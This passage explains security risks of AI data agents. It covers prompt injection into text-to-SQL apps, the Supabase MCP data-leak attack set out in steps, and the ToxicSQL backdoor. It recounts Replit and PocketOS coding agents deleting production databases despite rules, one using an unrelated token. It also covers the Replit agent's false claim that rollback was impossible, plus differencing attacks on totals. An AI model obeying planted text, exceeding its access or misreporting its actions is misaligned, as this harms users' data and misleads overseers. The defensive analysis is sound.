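Two of the applications have restrictions that hold whatever the model writes, so some attacks could not be tried on them. Dataherald, one of the five, has code that rejects commands that write to the database, which ruled out every attack that changes data. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, which ruled out the email attack.

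### The Lisbon group's defences

The group then built four defences. Query checking is an ordinary program that rejects any command except those that read. Query rewriting confines a query to rows that the user may see. If Baker's login entitled him only to his own contact details, and the model wrote a query for every address in `contacts`, the program would turn it into this:

```sql
SELECT email
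FROM (SELECT * FROM contacts WHERE customer = 'Baker') AS allowed;
```

The database runs the inner query first, so the outer one never reaches anyone else's address. Preloading puts the user's own records into the prompt, so the model has less need to query the database. A second model, the guard, has no access to the database. It inspects the returned rows and stops the run if they seem to contain an attack.

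| Attack | Effect | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with no rules in the prompt | Deletes or changes data | Query checking |
| Direct, with no rules in the prompt | Returns the whole table of users | Rewriting, preloading |
| Direct, despite a rule against writing | Deletes a table | Query checking |
| Direct, despite a rule limiting reads | Returns another user's records | Rewriting, preloading |
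| Text planted in a record | Gives another user a false answer | Guard |
| Text planted in a record | Changes another user's email address | Query checking, guard |

Query checking and rewriting are the strongest of the four defenses because neither relies on a model's judgement, and they add less than two milliseconds per query. Preloading looks weaker than the table implies, because an attacker can still try to make the model query the database as long as it has access.

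Only the guard stopped the false answer, because the query was legitimate and the harm came entirely from the text in a database row. The final version caught 99.55 per cent of 1,120 malicious prompts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. The malicious prompts were ones the analysts had written against applications with no guard, plus a language model's rewordings of them. Because the guard is another model reading the same text, an attacker who knew about it could write text to get past it, and could keep trying. Pedro and colleagues accept that targeted attacks may defeat it.

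The 2023 paper listed restricted database logins among its four defences. The 2025 version still advises developers to grant the lowest privileges necessary, but it replaced restricted logins with query checking in its list because a framework such as LangChain cannot set permissions inside the database.

### Findings since the first study

The models in those experiments are now obsolete, but the weakness is not confined to them. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) list three entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities for frameworks that ran model-written SQL with too little filtering. They also say that public reports of anyone destroying a customer's database this way remain rare, perhaps because companies disclose little and the systems are new. Fine-tuning makes crude attacks less likely to succeed, but they think current models still do not reliably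 separate instructions from data.

In 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues found substantial vulnerabilities in every kind of data agent they attacked, including two commercial cloud services. The same year, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models on a related attack, in which text leads the model to send web requests from inside a company's network. Susceptibility varied greatly between models, so a developer who relies on one model's resistance would have to test again each time the model changes.

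An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ToxicSQL, a method for hiding a backdoor in a text-to-SQL model. The attacker downloads an open model, trains it further on examples that pair a small trigger in the question, such as an extra punctuation mark, with a harmful query, and uploads the result for others to use. When the trigger appears, the model may drop the condition that limits a query to certain rows, add a command that deletes a table, or write a query that stalls the database. With poisoned examples making up only 0.44 per cent of the training data, the attack succeeded 79.41 per cent of the time, and the highest rate across 60 poisoned models was 85.81 per cent. *TrojanSQL*, an earlier attack of the same kind, had reported success rates of up to 99 per cent. ToxicSQL is designed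 to preserve performance on ordinary questions, so benchmarks that measure execution accuracy would not expose the backdoor. Cleaning the database would not help either, because the instruction isn't in it, but a restricted login would still limit the damage.

### The Supabase demonstration

None of the Lisbon group's planted texts leaked private records to the attacker. The best-known demonstration of such a leak came in 2025 and involved an assistant connected to a database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

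MCP is a common format for connecting models to outside tools, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of assistant and tool. A program called an MCP server lists the actions available on the database, such as listing the tables or running a query. The assistant's software passes the model's tool calls to this server, which returns the results as text. MCP doesn't prevent the model from treating that text as an instruction.

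Supabase is a company that provides databases to software developers, and it publishes an MCP server for them. General Analysis, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, set up a Supabase database for a customer-support service and connected it to the AI assistant in Cursor, a program for writing code. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, submits a support message with instructions for an AI assistant in it.
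2. A developer asks the assistant to list the latest support tickets.
3. The assistant queries the tickets and receives the attacker's text along with the rest.
4. Following that text, it reads private data elsewhere in the database and writes the data into the ticket.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads what the assistant has written.

The assistant could do this because it used a login called `service_role`. Supabase supports row-level security, in which the database decides row by row what each login may see, and such rules would keep a customer from seeing other people's data. But `service_role` bypasses all those rules, according to the General Analysis account quoted by Willison (2025) in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Neither the customer nor the developer's request needed such access. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) write in *Agents That Know Too Much* that data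 agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

Supabase replied that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), confirming the risk but saying that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. That is the vendor's own statement, and a customer might not notice a leak that looked like an ordinary reply on a support ticket. Still, General Analysis demonstrated the attack on a database it had set up for the purpose, and there is no public evidence that anyone lost data this way.

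Supabase also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which it said "remains fully enforced," but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Both accounts can be true, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules exempted the login the server used.

By then Supabase had introduced a read-only mode, an option to limit the assistant to one project, and a way to choose which tools it can use. It had also tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any commands in the results, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. Supabase said the warnings and classifiers reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data (real customers' live records), and to use development copies or anonymised data instead.

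This advice is sensible for software developers, who mostly need a database with the right structure. It is less useful to the firm's manager, because an anonymised copy could show that East paid the most but could not provide Chen's and Diaz's addresses. Many data agents exist to answer questions about live records.

### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker can use planted text to steal data from a system that can read private data, read content an attacker may have written, and send information out. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In the Supabase demonstration, one MCP server provided all three, because the assistant could read the private tables, read the tickets, and write into a ticket that the attacker could open.

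Supabase cites the same idea but lists the conditions as a model that interprets instructions, the ability to call tools, and access to sensitive data. Nearly every data agent meets all three. This version omits the channel to the attacker, which is often the easiest condition for a developer to remove.

A read-only login would have removed it here, since the assistant could not have written to the ticket. It would also have prevented the change of email address in the Lisbon experiments. But planted text can still influence what a read-only agent reads, and Supabase says prompt injection remains its chief concern even in that mode. If the firm's agent could also send email, as a manager trying to reach the customers in East might naturally want, it could leak the data by email without anyone writing to the database.

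Limiting the agent's login to the tickets table would put most of the private data out of its reach. The database would refuse a query for any other table, however persuasive the planted text. But the agent could no longer answer questions that combine tickets with payments, which may be what its users want it for. The tickets themselves would still be exposed, including other customers' complaints.

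Filtering the untrusted content can probably catch most attacks but not all, judging by the guard and Supabase's classifiers. Supabase also recommends that a person approve each tool call. This can block the last step of a leak if the person reads the call, but the company warns that users get tired of approving them and that part of a call may be off the screen.

### Keeping data from choosing actions

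Some designs try to restore the separation that a parameterised query provides. The simplest, which is the Lisbon group's first recommendation to developers, is to keep the model from writing SQL. The developer writes a set of queries with placeholders, and the model chooses one and supplies the values. Planted text can then only make the model choose the wrong query or supply a wrong value. To stop Baker from obtaining Chen's payments, the program should take the customer's name from the login and not from the model. However, users can ask only the questions that the developer foresaw, and much of a data agent's appeal is that it can answer others.

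CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) allows more freedom by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model decides which tools to call and how data moves between them, and never reads the untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but cannot call tools. If asked to summarise the customers' messages, the privileged model would plan one query for the messages, a summary by the quarantined model, and a reply to the manager. Baker's text would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot query `payments`. As with the placeholder, the structure of the task is fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

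Supabase recommends CaMeL to companies that run the whole system, including the model, but it gives no figures for how many attacks the design stops or how many ordinary tasks it prevents an agent from finishing. The effect on ordinary tasks matters because data agents normally adjust their plans to what they find. For example, an agent might sample a few rows of `ActivityHistory`, discover that they are change logs and switch to another table. A strict separation would block this along with the attack, because the agent's next query depends on database content. A developer might recover some flexibility by allowing the quarantined model to return only a choice between named tables, which would still limit what planted text could do.

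Neither design protects the content of the answer. The quarantined model could still follow a planted instruction to leave out every complaint, and the manager would receive a false summary even though the agent had called only the tools in its plan. Planted falsehoods that contain no instruction, such as an invented rule for calculating revenue, can also make the answer wrong.

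## Agents that delete or corrupt data, and ways to undo it

An agent that can change a database, not just read it, can save a wrong number there as well as report it, and other people and programs will then rely on that number.

Suppose the firm learns that Diaz paid 750 instead of 700, and the manager asks the agent to correct the record. The agent leaves out the condition that limits the change to Diaz:

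```sql
UPDATE payments SET amount = 750;
```

The command is valid, so the database sets all five payments to 750. The total rises from 3,100 to 3,750, and South and East now tie at 1,500. Even a correct query on these amounts will now return a wrong result, and a program that prints receipts from the table will print the wrong amounts. Tracing the total back to its records wouldn't expose the mistake, because the records are wrong and the table no longer contains the old amounts.

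Ang and colleagues describe today's data agents as largely read-only but expect that to change. They give the example of an agent that handles taxes. If the agent only estimates last quarter's revenue, a mistake produces a wrong estimate, but if it also corrects the accounts and files the return, the same mistake ends up in the books and in a legally binding document sent to the tax authority.

### Transactions, rollbacks, backups and branches

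A transaction is a group of commands that a database applies together or not at all. A program can roll back a transaction to restore the earlier values, but only before committing it. If the agent had run its update in a transaction, it could have noticed before committing that five rows had changed instead of one, and rolled back. Some products also use "rollback" to mean returning a whole project to an earlier saved state, which can undo committed changes.

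A backup is a copy of the data at a particular moment. Restoring it returns the data to that state and loses any changes made since.

A branch is a separate version of a database that an agent can change and then keep or discard. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a named, isolated state that starts from a parent state, can change independently, and shares as much unchanged data as possible with other branches.

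### The Replit deletion

The two best-known cases of agents deleting databases involved coding agents, which write and run software, not data-analysis products. The agents had credentials for a live database or for the service that hosted it. These cases are relevant to data agents because an agent that cleans tables or tunes a database needs similar credentials, and one that runs Python scripts may be able to read other credentials from files on the same machine. However, two publicised incidents can't show how often such deletions happen.

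Replit is a platform where people build software by giving instructions to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days working with its agent on a web app with a database of executive contacts. He had built the whole app on Replit and used Replit's database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Standing instructions in a file also required the agent to show him every proposal and get explicit permission before making any changes. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, according to screenshots described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Commands with names like this usually make a database match the schema in the project's code. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*,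 warns that they will delete any data that no longer fits.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had deleted the entire production database and that a rollback was impossible. On 18 July he wrote that the rollback had worked after all, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Replit had already documented that a rollback includes database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credited Replit with the recovery.

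Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said this should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also announced improvements to rollback and a new planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to the live system.

### The PocketOS deletion

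PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described what happened:

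1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It found that some credentials didn't match, and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted the system.
3. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program use an online service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
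4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the token, and Railway deleted the volume at once.

The volume contained both the production data and the backups that Railway made for customers. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

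Crane wrote this account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also wrote, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was running again with all its data. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but this was probably true only in the first days after the deletion.

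Accounts also differ on where the agent was working. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that PocketOS was using it on live infrastructure, whereas Crane says the task was in staging. They may just be emphasizing different parts of the incident, since the task in staging ended with a request that affected production. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent came to send the production volume's identifier.

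### The agents' explanations

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, and many headlines repeated the word.

The model generated this text, like its other output, from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and a question about why it had happened. A model asked to explain a failure will usually give an answer that sounds plausible, but the answer isn't guaranteed to describe what caused the failure. The guess about staging is plausible, but so are other explanations.

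The Replit agent's account was unreliable. It said it had run the command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, but it also said that this command had deleted the data. If the database already looked empty, the agent may have misread it, or something may have emptied it earlier. The agent was also wrong about whether a rollback would work, so a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

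Some parts of an agent's account can be checked against other evidence. Crane says the rules the PocketOS agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. If so, the agent had instructions against destructive actions, and they didn't prevent this one.

### Which safeguard addresses which fault

The PocketOS deletion had at least four contributing faults, and each calls for a different safeguard:

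| Fault | Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model treated deletion as a repair and apparently assumed it would affect only staging | A person reviews the plan before the agent acts | The reviewer might have noticed the deletion |
| The agent could read a token with access to the whole account | A token limited to domain changes | Railway would have refused the request |
| The API deleted the volume at once, without confirmation | Human approval, or a delay before permanent deletion | Crane could have refused or cancelled it |
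| The customer's backups were in the deleted volume | A separate backup that the token could not delete | Crane could have restored recent data himself |

A better model does not reliably fix the first fault. Crane had chosen Anthropic's most capable model at the time and given it explicit safety rules. The problem may also affect other vendors' models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user describes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wiping a Supabase database while trying to reset a password, though nobody has verified the report.

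Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single environment of a single project, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. But a token limited to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the production system, as seems likely, the token for managing them would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete its volume. Only a limit on the type of operation would clearly have prevented the deletion.

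Railway already had a safeguard for the third fault, but only on its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's loss on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway has since applied the same delay to API requests. A delay is a particularly good safeguard against deletion because it works even if nobody notices the mistake beforehand. It would not have helped with the firm's faulty update, which overwrote the amounts without deleting any rows.

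Confirmation steps are harder to get right. Crane wants a step that an agent cannot complete by itself, but one of his suggestions is typing the volume's name, which an agent can easily do. Approval by text message or email would work better if the agent cannot read the messages. Madden points out that when database tools stop at a warning, their error messages often include the option that skips it. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option and run the command again.

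Madden works for Prisma, which makes tools for managing databases. One recent version of its software blocks the most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is issuing them, until a person consents. The next version has no command for resetting a database, and it lists exactly what would be lost before making a change that would destroy data. It can also reject updates and deletions that have no condition. This check would have stopped the firm's faulty update, but not one with the condition `WHERE region = 'East'`, which would have changed Chen's payment as well as Diaz's. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Madden admits that no tool can stop an agent that has the database's credentials from connecting to it directly.

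At Replit, separate development and production databases would have kept the agent's mistake away from the live records. A read-only login during the freeze would also have protected them, because the database would have enforced the freeze, which was otherwise only an instruction.

### Separate backups

A backup protects against deletion only if the same action cannot also delete the backup. Copies in several data centres don't guarantee this, because a system that keeps them identical may copy the deletion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a case, not involving an AI agent, in which a large fund lost its data on Google Cloud even though Google copied it between regions. The fund still had a backup with another company.

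Railway says it keeps off-site backups for disasters whether or not a customer configures any. Abdelwahab says the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. Crane could not use that copy himself, and customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars while he waited.

Backups are less useful against corrupted records. If nobody notices the faulty update for two weeks, restoring a backup from before it would also remove two weeks of genuine payments. The firm would instead have to copy the five old amounts from the backup into the current table, then find every receipt and report that used the wrong ones.

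### How branching works

Branching tries to keep a mistake from reaching the live database in the first place. The firm's correction could go like this:

1. The database creates a branch. It copies few or no records at this point, because the branch and the main version share them.
2. The agent runs its faulty update on the branch. The database stores the changed data separately, so the main version keeps the original amounts.
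3. A program compares the versions. The correction should change one payment and bring the total to 3,150, but the program finds five changed payments and a total of 3,750.
4. The agent discards the branch, creates another, and runs the update with the missing condition.
5. The comparison now gives the expected result, and a person approves merging the branch into the main version.

Step 3 works only if somebody has specified what should change. A branch lets people and programs look for mistakes, but an error that passes the check still reaches the main version in step 5. Rules on the content of writes could block some of these errors.

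The agent's credentials must also be limited to the branch. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token gave the agent access outside it. A branch can't serve as a backup because it shares stored data with its parent, and deleting the underlying storage could destroy both. A branch also usually contains the same private records as its parent, so the firm still has to decide who may read them.

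Ordinary transactions can do part of this job, but Ang, Durand and colleagues argue that they aren't enough for agents. Databases are designed for short transactions, and a long one forces them to keep old versions of records. A program can set savepoints within a transaction and return to them, but returning to one discards the work done after it, so an agent can't keep two alternatives open and compare them.

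### BranchBench

Agents need many branches mainly when they search through alternatives. For example, an agent might decide which warehouse should ship each pending order. Each choice reduces that warehouse's stock and so affects later choices, so the agent compares the costs of complete plans. In Monte Carlo tree search, it tries many sequences of choices and explores the promising ones further. Each alternative needs its own branch, so one task can require thousands.

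BranchBench tests whether databases can support programs that repeatedly create a branch, change it, run queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes delete it. It includes five workloads: developing software, finding the transaction that caused a failure, cleaning data, tree search, and simulating many possible futures. Ang, Durand and colleagues tested Neon, Dolt, Xata, TigerData and PostgreSQL, which they used in two ways. No system completed all five workloads within the two hours allowed for each.

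Neon and Dolt could run the widest range of workloads. The Dolt version was DoltgreSQL, which is designed to work like PostgreSQL.

| Workload | Steps required | Neon finished | DoltgreSQL finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | all |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | all | all |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | all |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

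In the tree search, Neon therefore finished about 3 per cent of the steps and DoltgreSQL 17 per cent. The two systems had different problems. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but makes creating a branch about 25 times slower than in Dolt, and switching between branches up to 1,500 times slower. In Dolt a new branch is just a pointer to stored data, so creating one is nearly instant. But reads have to follow a tree of stored blocks that grows with branches and changes, and they were 5 to 4,000 times slower. (The slowdown was mainly in queries over a range of records. For single records, Dolt was faster than Neon.)

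Some of the failures come from the hosting companies' limits on customers. Neon allowed only 20 live branches at once, TigerData limited the rate of requests, and Xata cut off the researchers' access during the tests. Part of the difference in speed between Neon and Dolt is network delay, because Neon ran as a remote service while Dolt ran on the researchers' own server.

The results also matter more for large searches than for undoing mistakes, because the firm's correction needed two branches, which either system could handle. But only Dolt has full built-in support for comparing and merging branches. Neon can't merge them, so the agent would have to run the tested command again on the main version.

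*Git4Data* (September 2026) reports larger versions of some of these tests on a newer system, including four of the workloads on about 47 million rows and a simulation with 1,000 agents at once. The main bottleneck shifted from branching to the computing and storage capacity that the agents shared. The system's developers ran these tests themselves. Each of the four workloads used five agents for 20 steps, so the tree search had at most 100 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original test. The long search that Neon and Dolt could not handle therefore remains largely untested on the newer system.

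### Branching files and memory as well

Discarding a database branch doesn't undo what the agent has stored elsewhere. Suppose the agent reads the faulty total of 3,750 into a Python variable and saves it in a report file. If it then discards only the database branch, both copies remain, and the agent may use that figure later. Returning only the Python program to an earlier state causes a similar problem, because the program then continues as if the update had never happened while the table still contains it.

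Ang and colleagues therefore want to branch the database, the files and the memory of running programs together. An open connection makes this difficult, because a copied program must connect to the copied database, not the original. They propose using a database's own branching where it exists and saving the state of the operating system where it doesn't.

Checkpoint-lite (Chkpt) saves the state of a working environment so that an agent can return to it. In preliminary tests, it saved the file system in 66 milliseconds regardless of size, while a method based on containers (isolated environments for running software) took 11.21 seconds for 2 gigabytes. Chkpt took 1.46 seconds to save 1 gigabyte of memory and files together, while the container program Podman took 8.84 seconds using CRIU, a tool that saves running processes. The developers took these measurements themselves, and none of the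 tests included branching a database at the same moment.

*DeltaBox* (2026) saves the state while the agent waits for the model's next response, so most of the time spent saving doesn't delay the agent. It can restore a saved state in a few milliseconds if a frozen copy of the agent's process is still in memory, but takes longer if it has to read the state from a file.

A fast copy may not behave exactly like the original. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) used Podman and CRIU to save and restore environments while training agents that operate graphical interfaces. Restoring a saved state closed its network connections, so each copy had to make new ones. The researchers checked that the restored environments looked and scored the same, but they don't claim that the copies were fully equivalent or would behave identically when outside services were involved.

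### Emails, payments and other outside effects

Discarding a branch can't undo an action that has reached another system. If the agent emails Diaz about a payment of 750 and then discards the branch, Diaz still has the email. The firm can refund a mistaken payment, but the refund is a second transaction, and the recipient may already have acted on the first.

Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services should offer versions that an agent can branch, or that developers should replace those services with recorded or simulated responses while the agent explores. A simpler approach is to hold emails and payments in a queue until a person approves the merge. This works for a notice to Diaz, but not when the agent needs an answer before it can continue.

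Restoring a database from a backup can also make it inconsistent with the records that other services keep. When Crane restored the three-month-old backup, rental firms that had signed up after it was made disappeared from PocketOS's database. Stripe, which handled payments, still had them as customers and kept billing them. Before Railway recovered the missing data, Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

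## Private facts revealed by permitted queries

An agent with a read-only login can't damage a firm's records, but it can still reveal them to someone who shouldn't see them. The usual protection is to have the database refuse certain queries. This works well against a direct request for one person's payment, but badly against someone who asks for two permitted totals, one that includes that person and one that doesn't, and subtracts one from the other.

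### Access control

Lahjouji and Colaco describe access-control rules that can depend on a person's role, on other attributes or on the purpose of the request. Role-based control grants permissions to a job, such as finance director, and assigns people to it. Attribute-based control compares properties of the user and the data, so that a sales assistant for East can read only rows for East. Under purpose-based control, the firm might allow the use of email addresses for receipts but not for advertising.

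The rules can cover whole tables, columns or single rows. Denning and Denning explained how row rules work in *Data Security* (1979). If a user asks for the records that meet a condition $C$, and a restriction $R$ applies to that user, the program fetches only the records that meet both. When the assistant for East asks for all payments above 450, the database returns Chen's 500 and Diaz's 700 and leaves out Baker's 600 and Evans's 900. The Lisbon group's query rewriting worked the same way. The database or an ordinary program should apply the restriction, because Lahjouji and Colaco report that even strong models have done poorly on benchmarks of role-based permissions.

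### The shared service account

The restriction $R$ depends on who is asking, and Denning and Denning list correct identification of the user as the first assumption behind access control. A shared service account hides who is asking, so the same $R$ has to apply to both the intern and the finance director. A restriction that suits the intern would stop the director from working, so the firm will be tempted to give the account the director's access and rely on the model to withhold what the intern shouldn't see.

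To apply different rules to the two of them, the firm has to pass each user's identity through to the database:

1. The host program takes the identity from the user's sign-in, never from the chat or from anything the model writes.
2. It connects to the database under that user's own login, or attaches the identity to the session in a form that the row rules can read.
3. Somebody writes and maintains rules for every role.
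4. If the program reuses connections, it clears the old identity before the next user's request.

Some databases let an ordinary query change a session setting, which weakens the session method in step 2. A model that writes its own SQL could then change the identity, and an attacker could plant text that makes it do so. Separate logins avoid this, but a large company would have to manage thousands of them. The agent also has to keep each user's saved results separate. If it reuses the director's answer for the intern, the database doesn't check whether the intern is allowed to see it.

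### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose the firm has done all this, and has decided that the intern may see totals but not individual payments. The database therefore answers the intern only when a total covers at least two payments. (Without that minimum, the list of regional totals would already reveal Evans's payment, because North has only one.) The intern asks for two totals:

```sql
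SELECT SUM(amount) FROM payments;

SELECT SUM(amount) FROM payments
WHERE region <> 'North';
```

The database returns 3,100 and 2,200. The difference is 900, so anyone who knows that Evans is the only customer in North can tell that Evans paid 900. The first query covered five payments and the second covered four, so neither broke a rule. This is a differencing attack, the simplest case of compositional leakage, in which combining individually permitted answers discloses a protected fact.

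The problem is much older than data agents. Denning and Denning illustrate it with a database of secret political contributions, in which journalists gave 8,500 dollars in total and male journalists gave 3,500. Darwin is the only female journalist, so subtracting the second total from the first reveals that she gave 5,000.

Refusing queries about groups that include nearly everyone, as well as very small groups, still doesn't keep the payment private. If the firm allows only totals over two or three of its five payments, it blocks both of the intern's original queries. But the intern can ask for the total for East and North together (2,100) and for East alone (1,200), then subtract to get the same 900.

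Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, call a group like East a tracker. It adds enough unrelated records to make a forbidden query permissible, and the user then subtracts them. They also proved a more general result. Suppose the database has $n$ records and answers only queries over at least $k$ and at most $n-k$ of them. Any group $T$ with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ records is then a general tracker, which gives the total $q(C)$ for any group $C$ that is too small to ask about:

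$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(T) - q(\text{not } T)$$

Together, the first two groups on the right contain every record once and the records in $C$ a second time. The last two together contain every record exactly once, so subtracting them leaves $C$. The firm's table is too small to have a general tracker when $k$ is 2, but in a table of 1,000 customers, any group of 100 to 900 would work when the minimum is 50. Almost all databases have a general tracker, and it is usually easy to find. A minimum high enough to rule out general trackers would also rule out most useful statistics, and special trackers like East might still work.

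*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) gives an example in which users can ask for twelve totals over nine political contributors. Each total covers exactly three people, but the twelve answers together reveal what every person gave. Whether an answer is safe depends on what the user already knows, including earlier answers, and a rule applied to each query separately can't take that into account.

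### When an agent plans the queries

In the 1970s, a person had to work out which statistics to combine. *QuerySnout* (2022) automated the search for attacks on systems that answer statistical queries, and *QueryCheetah* (2024) made the search faster. With a data agent, the user may need neither special software nor bad intent. Suppose the intern asks what customers in North paid, and the database refuses because the group is too small. Agents routinely rewrite a query after an error. An agent that treats the refusal as an error could request the two larger totals, subtract one from the other and report 900.

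Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, note that much earlier research on leaks from agents assumed an attacker, although an agent can also expose sensitive information while handling a harmless request. In their taxonomy of attacks on data agents, Wang and colleagues call the deliberate use of permitted queries to uncover private facts "analytical reconstruction".

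Memory lets an agent combine answers from different days and different users. The director asks for the total on Monday, and the agent saves the answer, 3,100. On Friday the intern asks for the total outside North and then asks what Evans paid. The agent can subtract one total from the other without running another query, so the database has no query to refuse. If the agent requested both totals through a shared service account, the database's log shows two ordinary queries from one login. Several agents working together can also reveal private facts. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a study in which individually harmless contributions added up to a privacy violation.

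### Query auditing

Query auditing means keeping a history of answers and refusing any query that, combined with that history, would isolate too few records. The intern would receive the answer 3,100, but the system would then refuse the query whose answer is 2,200.

Dobkin and colleagues worked out when this can succeed. Suppose every query adds up exactly $k$ records, no two queries share more than $r$ records, and the user knows $l$ values beforehand. The user then needs at least

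$$1 + \frac{k-(l+1)}{r}$$

queries to determine an unknown value. For groups of 100 with an overlap of at most ten and no prior knowledge, this comes to 10.9, so ten queries can't reveal anyone's exact value. But the conditions are strict. People normally want totals over groups of different sizes that overlap heavily, such as last month's customers and this month's.

*The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) gives two main problems with refusing queries in this way: the computing needed to keep track of earlier queries, and collusion between users who pool their answers. Agents make both worse, because one question may take an agent twenty queries, and a shared memory pools the answers of users who have never spoken to each other. An auditor that treats the shared account as a single user would detect the pooling, but the director's questions would then count against what the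 intern may ask. Refusals can also reveal information, since an intern who is refused North's total learns that North has fewer than two payments.

Some auditors account for more than overlaps. ANGERONA, the system in *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017), limits what a user could infer about a set of secrets, given known probabilistic relations between records. It can guarantee this limit only for a restricted class of such relations, and someone has to specify the secrets in advance.

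### Adding noise

A database can also answer more queries but make each answer slightly inaccurate. Denning and Denning describe a test in which each query used a random selection of about 94 per cent of the matching records. Ordinary counts and sums were within 1 per cent of the true values, but results that relied on a tracker were wrong by several hundred per cent. A tracker subtracts one large answer from another to get a small difference, and the errors in both answers carry over. If the answers 101 and 100 can each be off by one, their difference of 1 can be off by two.

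If the database adds new noise to each answer, a user can repeat the question and average out the noise. Diffix, a query system that suppresses small groups, therefore tied its noise to the conditions in the query and to the set of records selected. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) showed that an attacker can choose pairs of queries so that subtracting one answer from the other cancels most of this noise. The amount of noise left depends on whether the two queries selected the same people, which is what the attacker wants to find out.

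Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about how much noisy answers can reveal. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the program that produces the noisy answer. $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so adding Evans's payment to the table or removing it changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 1.65.

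The usual method for totals is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives the distribution's scale as the sensitivity of the query divided by $\varepsilon$. Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the answer. If the firm caps payments at 1,000, the sensitivity of a total is 1,000, and the scale is 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000.

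The standard deviation of this noise is $\sqrt{2}$ times the scale, or about 2,830. When the intern subtracts one noisy total from another, the two independent errors combine to a standard deviation of 4,000. Evans's payment of 900 disappears in that. Unfortunately the firm's total does too, and about one time in ten the reported total would be negative. The noise depends on the cap and on $\varepsilon$ but not on the number of payments, so a large table fares much better:

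| | The firm's 5 payments | 100,000 payments with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 3,100 | 62,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | about 2,830 | about 2,830 |
| Noise as a share of the total | 91 per cent | 0.005 per cent |

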